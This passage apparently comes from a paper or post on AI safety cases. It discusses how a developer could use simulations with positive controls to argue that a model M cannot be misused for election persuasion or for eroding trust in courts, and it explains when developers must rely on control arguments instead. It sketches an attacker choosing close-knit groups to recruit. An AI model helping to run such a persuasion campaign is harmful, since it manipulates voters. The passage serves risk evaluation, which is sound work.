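The simulation tests whether an attacker could push that number above 0.68. Independent critics list the ways converts might persuade others, including messaging groups and press coverage. The simulated people must react to conversations at least as strongly as real people do. As a positive control, the simulation must also produce at least as much spread within households as an experiment on people found. The attacker then searches for the best people to recruit, perhaps members of close-knit groups. The claim passes if the worst result from any language model, including a margin for chance,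 is 0.65, which gives a total of about 271,000 votes. It fails if that result is 0.7, which gives about 317,000.

The claim expires on the day of the vote. Until then, the developer can check the numbers the claim depends on. If each convert persuades 0.6 others, the claim fails once a change in the model lets M succeed in more than about 32 of every 100 conversations, or once a change in the setting brings the price of a conversation below about $1.04.

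No developer could complete this argument today, because researchers haven't measured onward persuasion well enough, but the missing experiments are feasible. The claim would not cover a campaign with a $5 million budget. If the developer keeps campaigns small by limiting how much each customer can use M, that part of the argument relies on control rather than inability.

### A broad claim that fails

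Suppose the developer claims that nobody could use M to damage trust in democratic institutions. This claim fails the first condition because it doesn't name a method, country, period or size of effect. The developer rewrites it: "Over the next five years, nobody using M through social media posts, chatbots or messaging groups could lower average trust in the courts in this country by 0.5 points out of 10."

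The new version is specific enough to test, but it lacks a positive control, which would have to be a past campaign known to have lowered trust by about that much over several years. Trust in courts also falls because of scandals, recessions and unpopular rulings, so it is very hard to tell how much of a past decline a campaign caused.

A shorter campaign wouldn't be an adequate substitute. The FDA accepts past evidence of sensitivity only when the earlier trials had a similar design to the new one. The same caution makes sense here, because a simulator that accurately predicts the effects of four weeks of persuasion may be wrong about whether the effect of repeated messages grows or fades over five years.

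Failing at this step means that nobody knows whether the simulation would have revealed the harm. It doesn't show that M is dangerous, and the developer can still report the null result as weak evidence. But the developer needs a different argument for releasing M, such as that its safeguards are effective.

### Will any simulation ever meet the conditions?

None of the simulations of AI persuasion described so far meets all eight conditions, and critics might object that conditions this strict amount to rejecting every null result. But how much evidence a developer needs depends on the stakes.

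In the earlier example of a restriction that averted a loss of 20, a null result justified lifting it only if the simulator missed fewer than about 3.7% of real harms. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the simulator on 80 independent cases of known harm and having it detect all 80. If the loss were 5, a miss rate of up to 17.5% would be acceptable, and detecting all of 16 such cases would be enough.

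The critics are probably right about the most serious harms. Nobody has 80 campaigns with known effects on whole societies, and it is hard to see where they would come from. Sixteen experiments on households, workplaces or small towns would be expensive but possible, and they could support claims about short campaigns with limited reach.

A simulation that meets only some of the conditions can still be useful. For example, a null result should lower the estimate of danger more if the simulation included a positive control, because the control makes it less likely that the simulator missed a real harm.

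Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely less on inability arguments as AI systems become more capable, and to turn first to control arguments. Developers should already be making this change for persuasion in one-on-one conversations. If a model persuades people better than expert humans do, its developer can't claim that it is unable to persuade. The developer has to show either that its safeguards would stop a persuasion campaign or that the campaign would remain too small to do the harm.
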